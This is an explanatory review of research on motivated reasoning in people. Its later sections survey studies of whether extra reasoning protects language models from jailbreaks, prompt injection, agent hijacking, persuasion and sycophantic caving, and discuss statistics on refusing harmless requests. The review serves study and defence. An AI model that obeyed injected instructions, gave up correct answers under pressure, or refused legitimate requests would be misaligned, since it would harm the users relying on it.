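The researchers then used a statistical model to compare partisans who answered three numeracy questions correctly with those who answered seven. The less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to get the gun problem right when the correct answer suited their side. Among the more numerate, the difference was 45 points. The difference grew mostly because greater numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer when that answer suited the partisan's side, by 21 points for conservatives and 32 for liberals. When the correct answer favoured the other side, the gains were 3 and 11 points, and neither was statistically distinguishable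 from zero.

This pattern fits the prediction closely. But the most important figure, the difference between the two gaps, is 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the data are compatible with numeracy widening the gap by anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

Setting politics aside, people were also about 26 points more likely to get the gun problem right when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime, a result nobody had predicted. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides already expected a ban not to work. If so, some of the errors in their data came from prior beliefs rather than party loyalty.

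### The replications

Researchers have had trouble repeating the result in most attempts. The most thorough attempt is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). The original researchers had attributed earlier failures to small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a panel recruited to represent the American population, and checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that it was good enough. Their 2,355 participants, about twice the original number, each read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

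People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. Each step up on the researchers' measure of numeracy raised accuracy by about the same amount whether the answer suited their politics (11.1 points) or not (11.0 points).

On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half of participants did 19 points better when the correct answer suited their views, while the more numerate half did only 2 points better. This is the reverse of the original pattern, but the difference could be chance. Taxation was the only one of the five issues on which the gap was larger among more numerate people, as in the original study, and that could be chance too.

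Stagnaro and colleagues cite one independent success, in an Australian sample, along with six failures and three studies with mixed results. One of the mixed studies is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), though three of its five authors later described the result as a failure to find the pattern. In another, *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), 1,207 Swedes read tables about gender quotas and immigration with or without time pressure. The results gave clear evidence that people favoured the answers that suited their politics, so this study supports motivated reasoning in general more than it supports Kahan's claim about skill.

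The number of failed replications depends partly on how people define the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues count a study of immigration by Paul Connor and others as a failure. However, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), which appears to be an earlier account of the same work, reports that the effect was reproduced in 746 Western Europeans. It also reports that the highly numerate were not more polarised, which is the finding that matters here. Kahan's supporters have also disputed some of the failures. *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a guest post on the site of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, uses one of the six as an example of how not to judge a replication.

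At least one study did not find even the ordinary partisan bias. In October 2020, just before a presidential election, Maguire, Persson and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine (*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 2022). Republicans and Democrats read them in much the same way. Partisan bias seemed especially likely in that setting, so the result deserves some weight.

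### Making the right answer easier to see

If the bias depends on the problem being hard, making the problem easier should reduce it. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with about 2,000 non-Muslim residents of the United Kingdom. Their political table was about whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in towns with more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They measured ideology with a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism and compared people with especially high and low scores, about a third of each sample.

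Everyone tried the problem, then saw it again with help. In the first experiment, the help was a written explanation of the calculation, including the resulting percentages. In the second, the percentages appeared in the table, next to the counts.

The next table shows how much more accurate people were, in percentage points, when the right answer suited their ideology. The "after" figures for the first experiment are calculated from the averages that Gustafsson and colleagues report across both attempts.

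| Help given | Authoritarianism score | Advantage before help | Advantage after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Low | 18 | 14 |
| Written explanation | High | 23 | 9 |
| Percentages in the table | Low | 19 | 13 |
| Percentages in the table | High | 33 | 2 |

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that the percentages reduced the bias substantially but that the explanation reduced it only slightly, since that change could have been chance. They suspect that many people skipped the explanation, which is plausible. However, the contrast between the two kinds of help comes mostly from the high scorers, and each figure compares two groups of only about 40 people. For low scorers, the two kinds of help worked about equally well. Some of the improvement may also have come from trying the problem a second time, because the study had no group that did so without help.

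Yu and Opfer tried a different aid, drawing each row of the table as a line of fixed length, with one part shaded for the cases where crime rose and the rest for those where it fell, so that readers could compare the shares by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines than with the table, whether or not the answer suited the reader's politics. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an attempt by other researchers to simplify the problem by choosing easier numbers, which improved accuracy but left most of the bias in place. Readers with the easier numbers still had to work out that they needed to compare shares.

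The successful aids reduced the thinking people had to do. This fits Kunda's idea that evidence constrains motivated reasoning, since "75% against 84%" is harder to explain away than four raw counts. It also suggests that someone who wants to mislead a partisan audience with statistics would do better to present raw counts than percentages.

Neither British experiment found that numerate people were more biased towards their own ideology, but both found that they lost more accuracy when the topic was political. In the first, highly numerate people got 89% right with the skin cream and 68% with the prayer rooms, while those with low numeracy scores did equally badly with both. It looks as though some skilled people don't bother to calculate when they think they already know the answer. Gustafsson and colleagues cite a 2022 work by Jesper Strömbäck and others as evidence that the numerate are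 more biased, but it is an edited book on resistance to knowledge, not a replication of the experiment.

### Wanting something or just believing it

In the 1970s, critics of earlier research on motivated reasoning raised a difficulty that also applies to all of these experiments. People might reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions seem likely given what they already believe, not because they want them to be true.

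Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences*, apply the objection to research on politics. When experimenters change a result so that it goes against someone's party, it also goes against that person's beliefs about the issue. A liberal who reads that a gun ban increased crime finds the result unwelcome and, given their existing beliefs, improbable. Either could explain a more sceptical response.

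A small calculation shows that belief alone can be enough. Suppose someone is 90% sure that gun bans reduce crime, and has no feelings about it either way. They think that 80% of studies are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. If a study finds that the ban reduced crime, the chance that it is sound is

0.8 × 0.82 / (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 87%

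where 0.82 is the chance that a sound study would agree with this reader (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the study finds the opposite, the chance is

0.8 × 0.18 / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 59%

This reader trusts the study that supports their view much more than the one that contradicts it, as a biased partisan would, but has only followed the rules of probability. Their suspicion of the contradicting study is reasonable if the 90% was reasonable.

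The calculation applies best to experiments in which people judge the quality of evidence. In a 2013 experiment by Kahan, partisans took the Cognitive Reflection Test and rated how valid it was as a measure of open-minded thinking. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others had read that sceptics do. Each side rated the test as more valid when it had read that its own side scored higher, and the people with the highest scores disagreed most about the test's validity. A conservative who sincerely thinks climate sceptics are more open-minded has a reason to doubt a test that finds the opposite.

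The gun table is different because the question is what the numbers show, not whether the ban works. Gustafsson and colleagues argue that answering it from prior beliefs is a mistake, wherever those beliefs came from. That seems right, but the mistake need not be motivated. In the COVID-19 experiment, one table compared how often people with COVID-19 and people with flu had a dry cough. It came in two versions, with numbers supporting opposite conclusions. Averaged across both, 86% of participants concluded that the cough was more common with COVID-19. Their political identities presumably didn't depend on the answer. They had heard that a dry cough was a symptom of COVID-19 and read the table accordingly.

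Kahan replies, in a passage Maguire and colleagues quote, that people's wish to agree with their group may cause both their earlier belief and their reading of the new evidence. If so, a correlation between the two wouldn't be evidence against motivated reasoning. This is a fair point, but it also means that these experiments can't establish motivated reasoning. *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, similarly acknowledges that motivated reasoning isn't established just by showing that people keep their opinions after seeing contrary evidence, because they may have weighed that evidence fairly and still had stronger reasons on the other side.

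Researchers have tried to separate the effects of motivation and prior belief by measuring beliefs directly. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants for their position on the issue before showing them the table. After accounting for this, they found that people were still 8 points more accurate if the answer suited their political identity, and a further 6 points more accurate if it matched their earlier belief. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of an invented study, and some did so without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to bias in the ratings. Neither study is conclusive, since people may say they believe something because they want it to be true,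 but both suggest that motivation accounts for some of the bias.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, raised the alternative possibility that skilled reasoners rely more heavily on their earlier beliefs, which would make them look more partisan without being more motivated. The evidence is divided. Yu and Opfer found motivated numeracy among their 1,000 participants when they grouped people by their earlier attitude to gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues, whose sample was larger and more representative, did not find it with either grouping.

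*Bayesian or biased?* avoids much of the problem by calculating what each person ought to believe. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans rated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times out of three. Later they rated the statements again. Seeing TRUE should double a person's odds that the statement is true, and seeing FALSE should halve them. Someone who starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and sees TRUE should move to 8 to 1, or 89%. Someone who starts at 20% and sees TRUE should move to 33%, so two people can both update correctly and still disagree.

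People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the correct figure and showed little sign of favouring their own side more. This is good evidence that reflective people aren't worse at using new information. It tests Kahan's theory less completely, because a one-word signal gives a clever partisan nothing to argue with, unlike a newspaper article or a real study.

### Reasons that come after the choice

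Motivated reasoning at least influences the conclusion. In rationalisation, the decision comes first and the reasons play no part in it.

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found evidence of this in 1975 with a puzzle about cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and four cards show, for example, B, L, 3 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a B on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The answer is B and 7, because only a card with a B and a number other than 3 would break the rule, but most people choose B and 3.

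Wason and Evans also tested a rule with a negative, "If a card has a B on one side, it does *not* have a 3 on the other." Most people correctly chose B and 3, and explained that a 3 behind the B would prove the rule false. But when the same people worked on the rule without the "not", they again tended to pick B and 3, and now wrote that these cards could prove the rule true. If they had chosen cards by looking for ones that could break the rule, they should have done so with both rules. A simpler explanation is that they picked the cards mentioned in the rule, which were the same in both versions, and then wrote whatever justified that choice.

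In a follow-up the next year, Evans and Wason gave people the puzzle with a supposed solution and asked them to explain why it was correct. Different groups received different solutions, most of them wrong. People confidently justified whichever solution they were given.

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall went further and got people to explain choices they had never made. In their first experiment, published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

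Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the remaining trials, participants explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. The explanations were about as detailed, confident and emotional as the ones participants gave for their real choices.

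Some participants had two or five seconds to look at each pair, and others had as long as they wanted. Those with unlimited time noticed more of the swaps but still missed most of them.

People may not care much about strangers' faces, but Johansson, Hall and their colleagues have since studied things people might be expected to know about themselves.

| Study | What the researchers swapped | How often people noticed |
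|---|---|---|
| Faces (2005) | Which of two photographs the person had chosen | 13% of swaps at the time, at most 26% in all |
| Supermarket tasting (2010) | Which of two jams or teas the shopper had preferred | No more than a third of swaps |
| Moral opinions (2012) | Two statements in the person's completed questionnaire, reversed in meaning | 69% of people accepted at least one reversal |
| Election survey (2013) | Answers on issues dividing the Swedish left and right | No more than 22% of altered answers |

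Some shoppers in the supermarket accepted grapefruit jam as the cinnamon-apple jam they had just picked. In the moral survey, many people argued for the opposite of the view they had marked on the form a few minutes earlier.

The experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice, because people produce the same kind of explanation when it cannot be true. They do not prove that all reasons are invented. Someone who picks a face in two seconds may have had no reasons, and someone handed their own questionnaire has good grounds to trust it. Moral and political surveys also contain many statements that people have never thought about.

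Arguing for a position can help persuade people of it, even if they never held it before. In experiments that Thomas Strandberg and colleagues published in 2018, people stated their political opinions, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also been asked to give arguments for them. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, so skill seems to have offered some protection here, but a strong interest in politics did not.

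### Reasoning as a way to argue

Most psychologists treat these results as evidence of faults in a system meant to find the truth. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning instead evolved mainly for argument, to help people convince others and to help listeners decide whether to be convinced.

This would explain why people look mostly for reasons that support their own side, since finding points for the opposition doesn't help an advocate persuade anyone. It would also explain why the reasons are often poor. In a conversation, it's efficient to start with whatever argument comes to mind and improve it only if the other person objects. Someone thinking alone hears no objection, so they don't improve their first argument.

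The theory also predicts, more hopefully, that people should be better at judging others' arguments than their own, because listeners who accepted bad arguments would be easy to exploit. In 2016 Mercier, Johansson, Hall and Emmanuel Trouche tested this with a version of the choice blindness trick. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. Later they saw another person's answer and argument for the same problems, and decided whether to change their minds. For one problem, the argument presented as another person's was the participant's own, and the answer shown as the participant's was one they had not given.

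About half of the participants noticed that the argument presented as a stranger's was their own. Of those who did not, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected the argument they had written a few minutes before. They rejected it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were being more discerning and not just more hostile to a stranger.

The result leaves out everyone who recognised their own argument, and they may well have been the people who had thought about it most. The participants also believed they were reading an argument against their own position, so the experiment shows that people examine opposing arguments well. It is weaker evidence about how they treat a stranger who agrees with them, and a competent manipulator will try to appear to agree. The Dutch students, for example, hardly ever mentioned the flaws in a stranger's attractive case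 for an oral exam.

Mercier and Sperber also point to the benefits of discussion. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved a version of Wason's card puzzle, compared with about 75% of small groups. Unlike many real disputes, the puzzle has an answer that one person can demonstrate to the others. A group whose members all want the same conclusion may also never hear a useful objection. A second opinion from someone with no stake in the answer is still likely to help more than another hour of thinking alone. Scammers who tell victims to keep a prize secret prevent them from getting that second opinion.

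The evolutionary part of the theory is much harder to test than its predictions about behaviour. Other accounts could explain why people find it easier to criticise an opponent's argument than their own. For example, they may have already used their best ideas in writing their own argument.

### Are better reasoners more biased?

Opinion surveys also supported Kahan's claim. *Bayesian or biased?* lists many in which the best educated or most scientifically literate partisans disagree the most on questions such as the causes of climate change and the risks of fracking. If careful reasoning brought people closer to the truth, one might expect these partisans to agree more than others do.

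However, surveys can't show that reasoning causes this pattern. Educated partisans also follow the news more closely and may know their own side's positions better. A reader who has learnt more from biased sources can hold more extreme opinions without reasoning any worse. The pattern may also be less general than it seemed. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023) concludes that educators should concentrate on science literacy and critical thinking rather than on the ideologies thought to divide people. This would be poor advice if better thinking drove partisans apart.

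The bias towards congenial conclusions is well supported. It has appeared in American, British and Swedish samples and on topics from gun control to refugees, though the COVID-19 tables are a rare exception. The difference in accuracy was about 9 percentage points in Stagnaro and colleagues' sample and as much as 45 points among the more numerate partisans in the original experiment. It is unclear how much of the bias comes from wanting a conclusion and how much from already believing it, but both probably matter.

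The evidence that skill in reasoning makes the bias worse is much weaker. The original result was imprecise, most replications have not found the effect, and the best replication found no trace of it in a sample that one of the original researchers had approved. Sultan and colleagues found a small "motivated reflection" effect for news headlines, which gives the claim some support, but Bago, Rand and Pennycook saw no change in partisan bias when they gave people more time to think. Most likely, skilled reasoners are more accurate than other people on political questions and about equally partisan. Their ability protects them less than one might expect, because they may not use it on a charged topic.

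## Does more reasoning make language models harder to manipulate?

In the human experiments, more time to think usually improved people's judgement a little, as long as they knew something relevant to the question. If language models are similar, extra reasoning should help most when a model has a clear rule or a relevant fact to check against. The evidence fits this fairly well, but reasoning made models easier to manipulate in some tests and made hardly any difference in several of the most recent tests.

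### Training a model to consult written rules

The case for protection starts with OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how Melody Guan and colleagues trained o1 and related reasoning models to handle harmful requests. They taught the models the rules directly, whereas earlier models had to infer them from examples of good and bad answers.

OpenAI's researchers began with a reasoning model that had received no safety training. They showed it requests together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and it produced reasoning that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model with access to the policy scored the results, and the researchers kept the better ones. They then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so that it learnt to recall the rules without being shown them. A final round of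 reinforcement learning rewarded answers that the scoring model rated as following the policy. In OpenAI's published example, o1 identifies a disguised request for help evading the police, goes through the relevant rules and refuses.

o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous. So it seems to have become better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and not just more suspicious.

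This doesn't show that reasoning was responsible. o1 differed from the other models in many ways, and the training taught it both the rules and the habit of thinking about them. The nearest human equivalent is teaching people how to spot a fake website, which looked more promising than telling them to think harder.

### Giving the same model more time

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, without training either model against the attacks.

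In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text that an attacker controlled. The attacker succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. At any given level of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model answered questions using a web page that contained hostile instructions.

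These tests count how often the attacker got the intended answer, so a model that never answered would also look robust. The researchers' image tests avoid this problem because they score correct answers. A version of o1 generally classified both ordinary and deliberately altered photographs more accurately when it reasoned more.

Extra reasoning did not clearly help when an attacker could freely reword requests for harmful information. At every level of reasoning, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because the rules were ambiguous, so some answers the grader counted as failures may not have broken the model's policy. From the human evidence, we would expect little benefit when there is nothing definite to check against.

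Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content policies, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Average attempts per success | Approximate success rate per attempt | Prompts from other levels that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9% | 36% |
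| 2 | 16.8 | 6% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4% | 19% |

The averages are rough, with only 20 successes behind each, but the lowest level was clearly the weakest. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker who made 50 would get through at least once with a probability of

lowest level: 1 − (1 − 1/11.0)^50 ≈ 99%

highest level: 1 − (1 − 1/22.6)^50 ≈ 90%

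Reasoning roughly halved the success rate of a single attempt but would barely slow down a persistent attacker. Someone sending phishing emails usually gets one chance with each reader, whereas someone attacking a model can often keep trying.

Zaremba and colleagues also found that attackers can sometimes get a model to reason less, which makes it easier to fool. A scammer's deadline similarly leaves people less time to think, though a model's developer can monitor for unusually short reasoning.

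### Open models, and who can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 smaller models whose weights are public, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They set the length of the reasoning, using limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its limit, they inserted text that made it stop reasoning and answer, and when it was about to stop early, they added "Wait" so that it continued.

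Longer reasoning generally made the models better at ignoring stray instructions in a document. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ignored them about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% with 16,000. How often it kept a secret it had been told to protect also rose, from about 60% to 80%. But longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned.

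The difference probably comes from the models' instructions. In the first test, the prompt included an explicit rule against following any instructions in the data, and a model that reasoned for longer had more opportunity to notice and apply it. The harmful requests came with no such rule. Wu and colleagues suggest that it is often ambiguous whether a request is harmful, which agrees with the earlier results for o1.

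A model trained to reason at length may do badly if someone interrupts it after 100 tokens. These results, like the human time-pressure experiments, may therefore mostly show the harm of cutting reasoning short rather than a benefit from reasoning longer than normal.

Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning text instead of the final answer, and the result reversed. One of the R1 models kept its reasoning free of the unwanted material about 90% of the time with the smallest limit, but less than 20% of the time with the largest. The researchers explain this with a simple piece of probability. If each token has some small chance p of containing the material, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is

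1 − (1 − p)^L

With an invented p of 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

If a model considers the wrong answer for a while as it reasons, this matters if the attacker can read the reasoning or if the model uses tools before it has reached a conclusion. Otherwise it may be harmless. A person deciding whether to trust an email may also consider the wrong answer for a while without being fooled.

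*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a more general explanation of why the benefits of reasoning vary so much between models. It proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attack resembles material from the model's training, and finds that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that were already robust. In Bago, Rand and Pennycook's experiment on news headlines, more reflective people likewise gained more from extra time.

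### When longer reasoning makes a simple question harder

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer to all 2,500 such questions was two.

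Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy on the questions with code improved with more reasoning. The other models' reasoning text often included the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them all, which suggests why they went wrong.

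This resembles Philip Tetlock's finding that people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details.

In the most dramatic result, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers to the questions with five distractions. But the researchers had let the model choose how much to reason, and it may have written more because it was already confused. When they set the amount of reasoning themselves, they did not see the same collapse. The results for Claude Opus 4 are more convincing because its accuracy fell under both methods.

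Longer reasoning did no such damage on standard arithmetic tests, so the problem depends on the material. In a grade prediction task, longer reasoning shifted models from sensible predictors towards plausible but wrong ones, but giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

These distractions are relevant to manipulation, even though none was an attempt to deceive, because a scammer's email also contains details included only to distract the reader.

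### Prompt injection with reasoning switched on and off

The models in those experiments are now old. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model in July 2026, gives more recent figures for prompt injection. It compares three models with reasoning on and off as they write code, operate a computer through its screen, and browse the web. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

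| Setting | Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

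Reasoning made a large difference in only three of the nine comparisons, and in one of those it made the model easier to manipulate. The human evidence would suggest a modest benefit in all nine. Reasoning cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by more than half in coding, but nearly doubled it in the browser. The third large difference, a benefit for Sonnet 5 in computer use, is less certain because that test had only 14 scenarios. The differences in the other six comparisons were small.

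It isn't clear why Opus 4.8's results went in opposite directions in the coding and browser tests. An automated attacker developed on earlier models produced the coding attacks, while professional human testers wrote the browser attacks, and each set may have worked better against one mode than the other.

The choice of model mattered far more than whether it reasoned. With reasoning on, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the success rate of browser attacks from 31.5% to 3.7%, and Anthropic's strongest safeguards then reduced it to zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. When so few attacks succeed, reasoning has little left to prevent, so these figures don't contradict the idea that reasoning helps robust models most, but they suggest that developers now get most of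 the protection in other ways.

Other models do worse with reasoning. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), switching on reasoning made Alibaba's Qwen-Flash more likely to carry out injected instructions in nearly every scenario. In banking tasks, one type of attack succeeded 66% of the time with reasoning and 33% without it. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at completing the attacker's task but not at recognising the attack. There was a hint of this in one of the maths tests on o1-mini, where the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven. A little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed it to do the multiplication.

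*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) looks at when a model's response to an injected hostile instruction is settled. Its measure, V, is the share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed when the model reads the instruction. V would be 1 if half of the situations always led to compliance and the other half never did, and 0 if the model complied half the time in every situation. In a matched comparison, switching on reasoning lowered V by 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.46), so more of the variation depended on what the model wrote afterwards.

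More reasoning gives the model a chance to notice the attack, but also a chance to reason its way into complying. Noticing the injection was not enough to prevent compliance. Most of the runs that ended in compliance had discussed the injection early in the reasoning, as had nearly half of those that ended in resistance.

### Fewer refusals, or better ones?

Reasoning can also make models less likely to refuse requests. *PowerBench* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 576 requests for help with shifting power and 192 control requests. At the first level of reasoning above minimal, the odds of refusal were 0.31 times the odds without reasoning (95% interval 0.11 to 0.88). At the next level, they were 0.21 times the odds without reasoning (0.08 to 0.54). A model that refused 30% of requests without reasoning would therefore refuse about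 12% at the first level and 8% at the second.

People usually became slightly more sceptical of headlines when they had time to think, whereas the models refused fewer requests when they reasoned. That is an improvement if they worked out that alarming requests were legitimate, but not if they found excuses for dangerous ones, and the overall odds don't show which happened. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) gives an example of the second kind, in which the small model Qwen3-4B refused to recommend a risky trading strategy with reasoning off, but reasoned step by step towards helping with it on.

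A test that penalises both kinds of mistake is *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026). Here models had to classify prompts as attacks or not, much as people in the phishing experiments sorted emails. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

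Every model scored higher without reasoning, the opposite of the human results with emails and websites. However, the models had only a small reasoning allowance, and the researchers used one fixed cut-off for flagging a prompt. If reasoning made a model more or less cautious, its F1 could fall at that cut-off even if it could still tell attacks from other prompts just as well.

Needless refusals have become rare in some current models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, the model refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's standard test, while Opus 5 refused 0.09% and Sonnet 5 refused 0.59%. These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Fable 5.1 always reasons and Anthropic pools the results with and without reasoning for models that can do both. There is still a trade-off between helping and refusing.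 In Anthropic's agent tests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

### Persuasion by another model

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested arguments rather than the instructions used in most of the attacks above. They had seven models try to persuade one another on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. The persuader argued for a wrong answer to a question that the other model had initially answered correctly. Three of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, could run with reasoning on or off.

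Models were harder to persuade when they reasoned. They adopted the wrong answer 3.4 percentage points less often on average, and 10.4 points less often when the persuader also sent its own chain of thought. This is a modest benefit on questions whose answers the model knew, and about what we would expect from the human results.

(Because the models started out right, though, changing their minds was always a mistake. A model that had simply become more stubborn would have produced the same result.)

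*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a comparable finding in people. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking more were less open to persuasion by a mistaken AI, by 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation of enjoyment. Expertise in physics, logic or probability gave no clear protection. This fits poorly with the idea that thinking helps mainly by drawing on what people know, although the link between enjoying effortful thinking and resisting persuasion was weak and inconsistent within the individual experiments.

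A persuader did much better when it sent its chain of thought, with a success rate of 65.8% against 46.3% without. But the quality of the reasoning explained little of this. Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length:

| What the persuader sent with its argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
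| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Length by itself seems to have been persuasive. According to the elaboration likelihood model, surface cues such as length should matter less to an audience that is thinking hard. Comparing the effect of padding on the same model with its reasoning on and off would test this. Content did matter in one respect. Sending reasoning from a different model, which may well have contradicted the argument, made the persuader less convincing than sending no reasoning.

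### A user who keeps insisting

A user can also push back without an argument, for example by just saying that the answer is wrong. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives in without new evidence, and they usually measure it by how often the model changes its answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of 11 frontier models, points out that this measure treats correcting a mistake the same as abandoning a correct answer. The measure again confuses discernment with suspicion, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

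*Room to Reconsider* (2026) distinguishes caving in from self-correction, and finds that reasoning allows them to act as separate tendencies. When a model couldn't finish its reasoning, both behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, and reducing one reduced the other. When it had room to reason, self-correction became the larger effect. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning can help a model tell when to change its answer, and it is stronger than anything in the two-response experiments on the bat-and-ball problem, where people rarely corrected a wrong first answer.

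More corrections than capitulations isn't always enough. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and pushback turns a share s of its right answers wrong and a share r of its wrong answers right. Accuracy improves only if

(1 − a) × r > a × s

A model that is right 80% of the time has four right answers for every wrong one, so pushback improves its accuracy only if it corrects its errors at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right answers. If it corrects 30% of its errors and abandons 5% of its right answers, pushback fixes six answers out of 100 and spoils four. The more accurate a model is to begin with, the more likely a user's doubts are to make it worse.

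Repeating a false claim doesn't always make a model more likely to accept it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both text and images, applying pressure either once or over several turns. The form of pressure that worked best when applied once, called "Statement", changed 58% of answers when used once and 52% when used over several turns. Grok 4.2, a reasoning model, gave way in its reasoning far less under repeated pressure (11%, against 37% when pressed once), while three of the five models did so more. One might expect repetition to work more consistently, since people tend to believe a false headline more readily if they think they have seen it before. The paper did not compare these results with results when reasoning was switched off.

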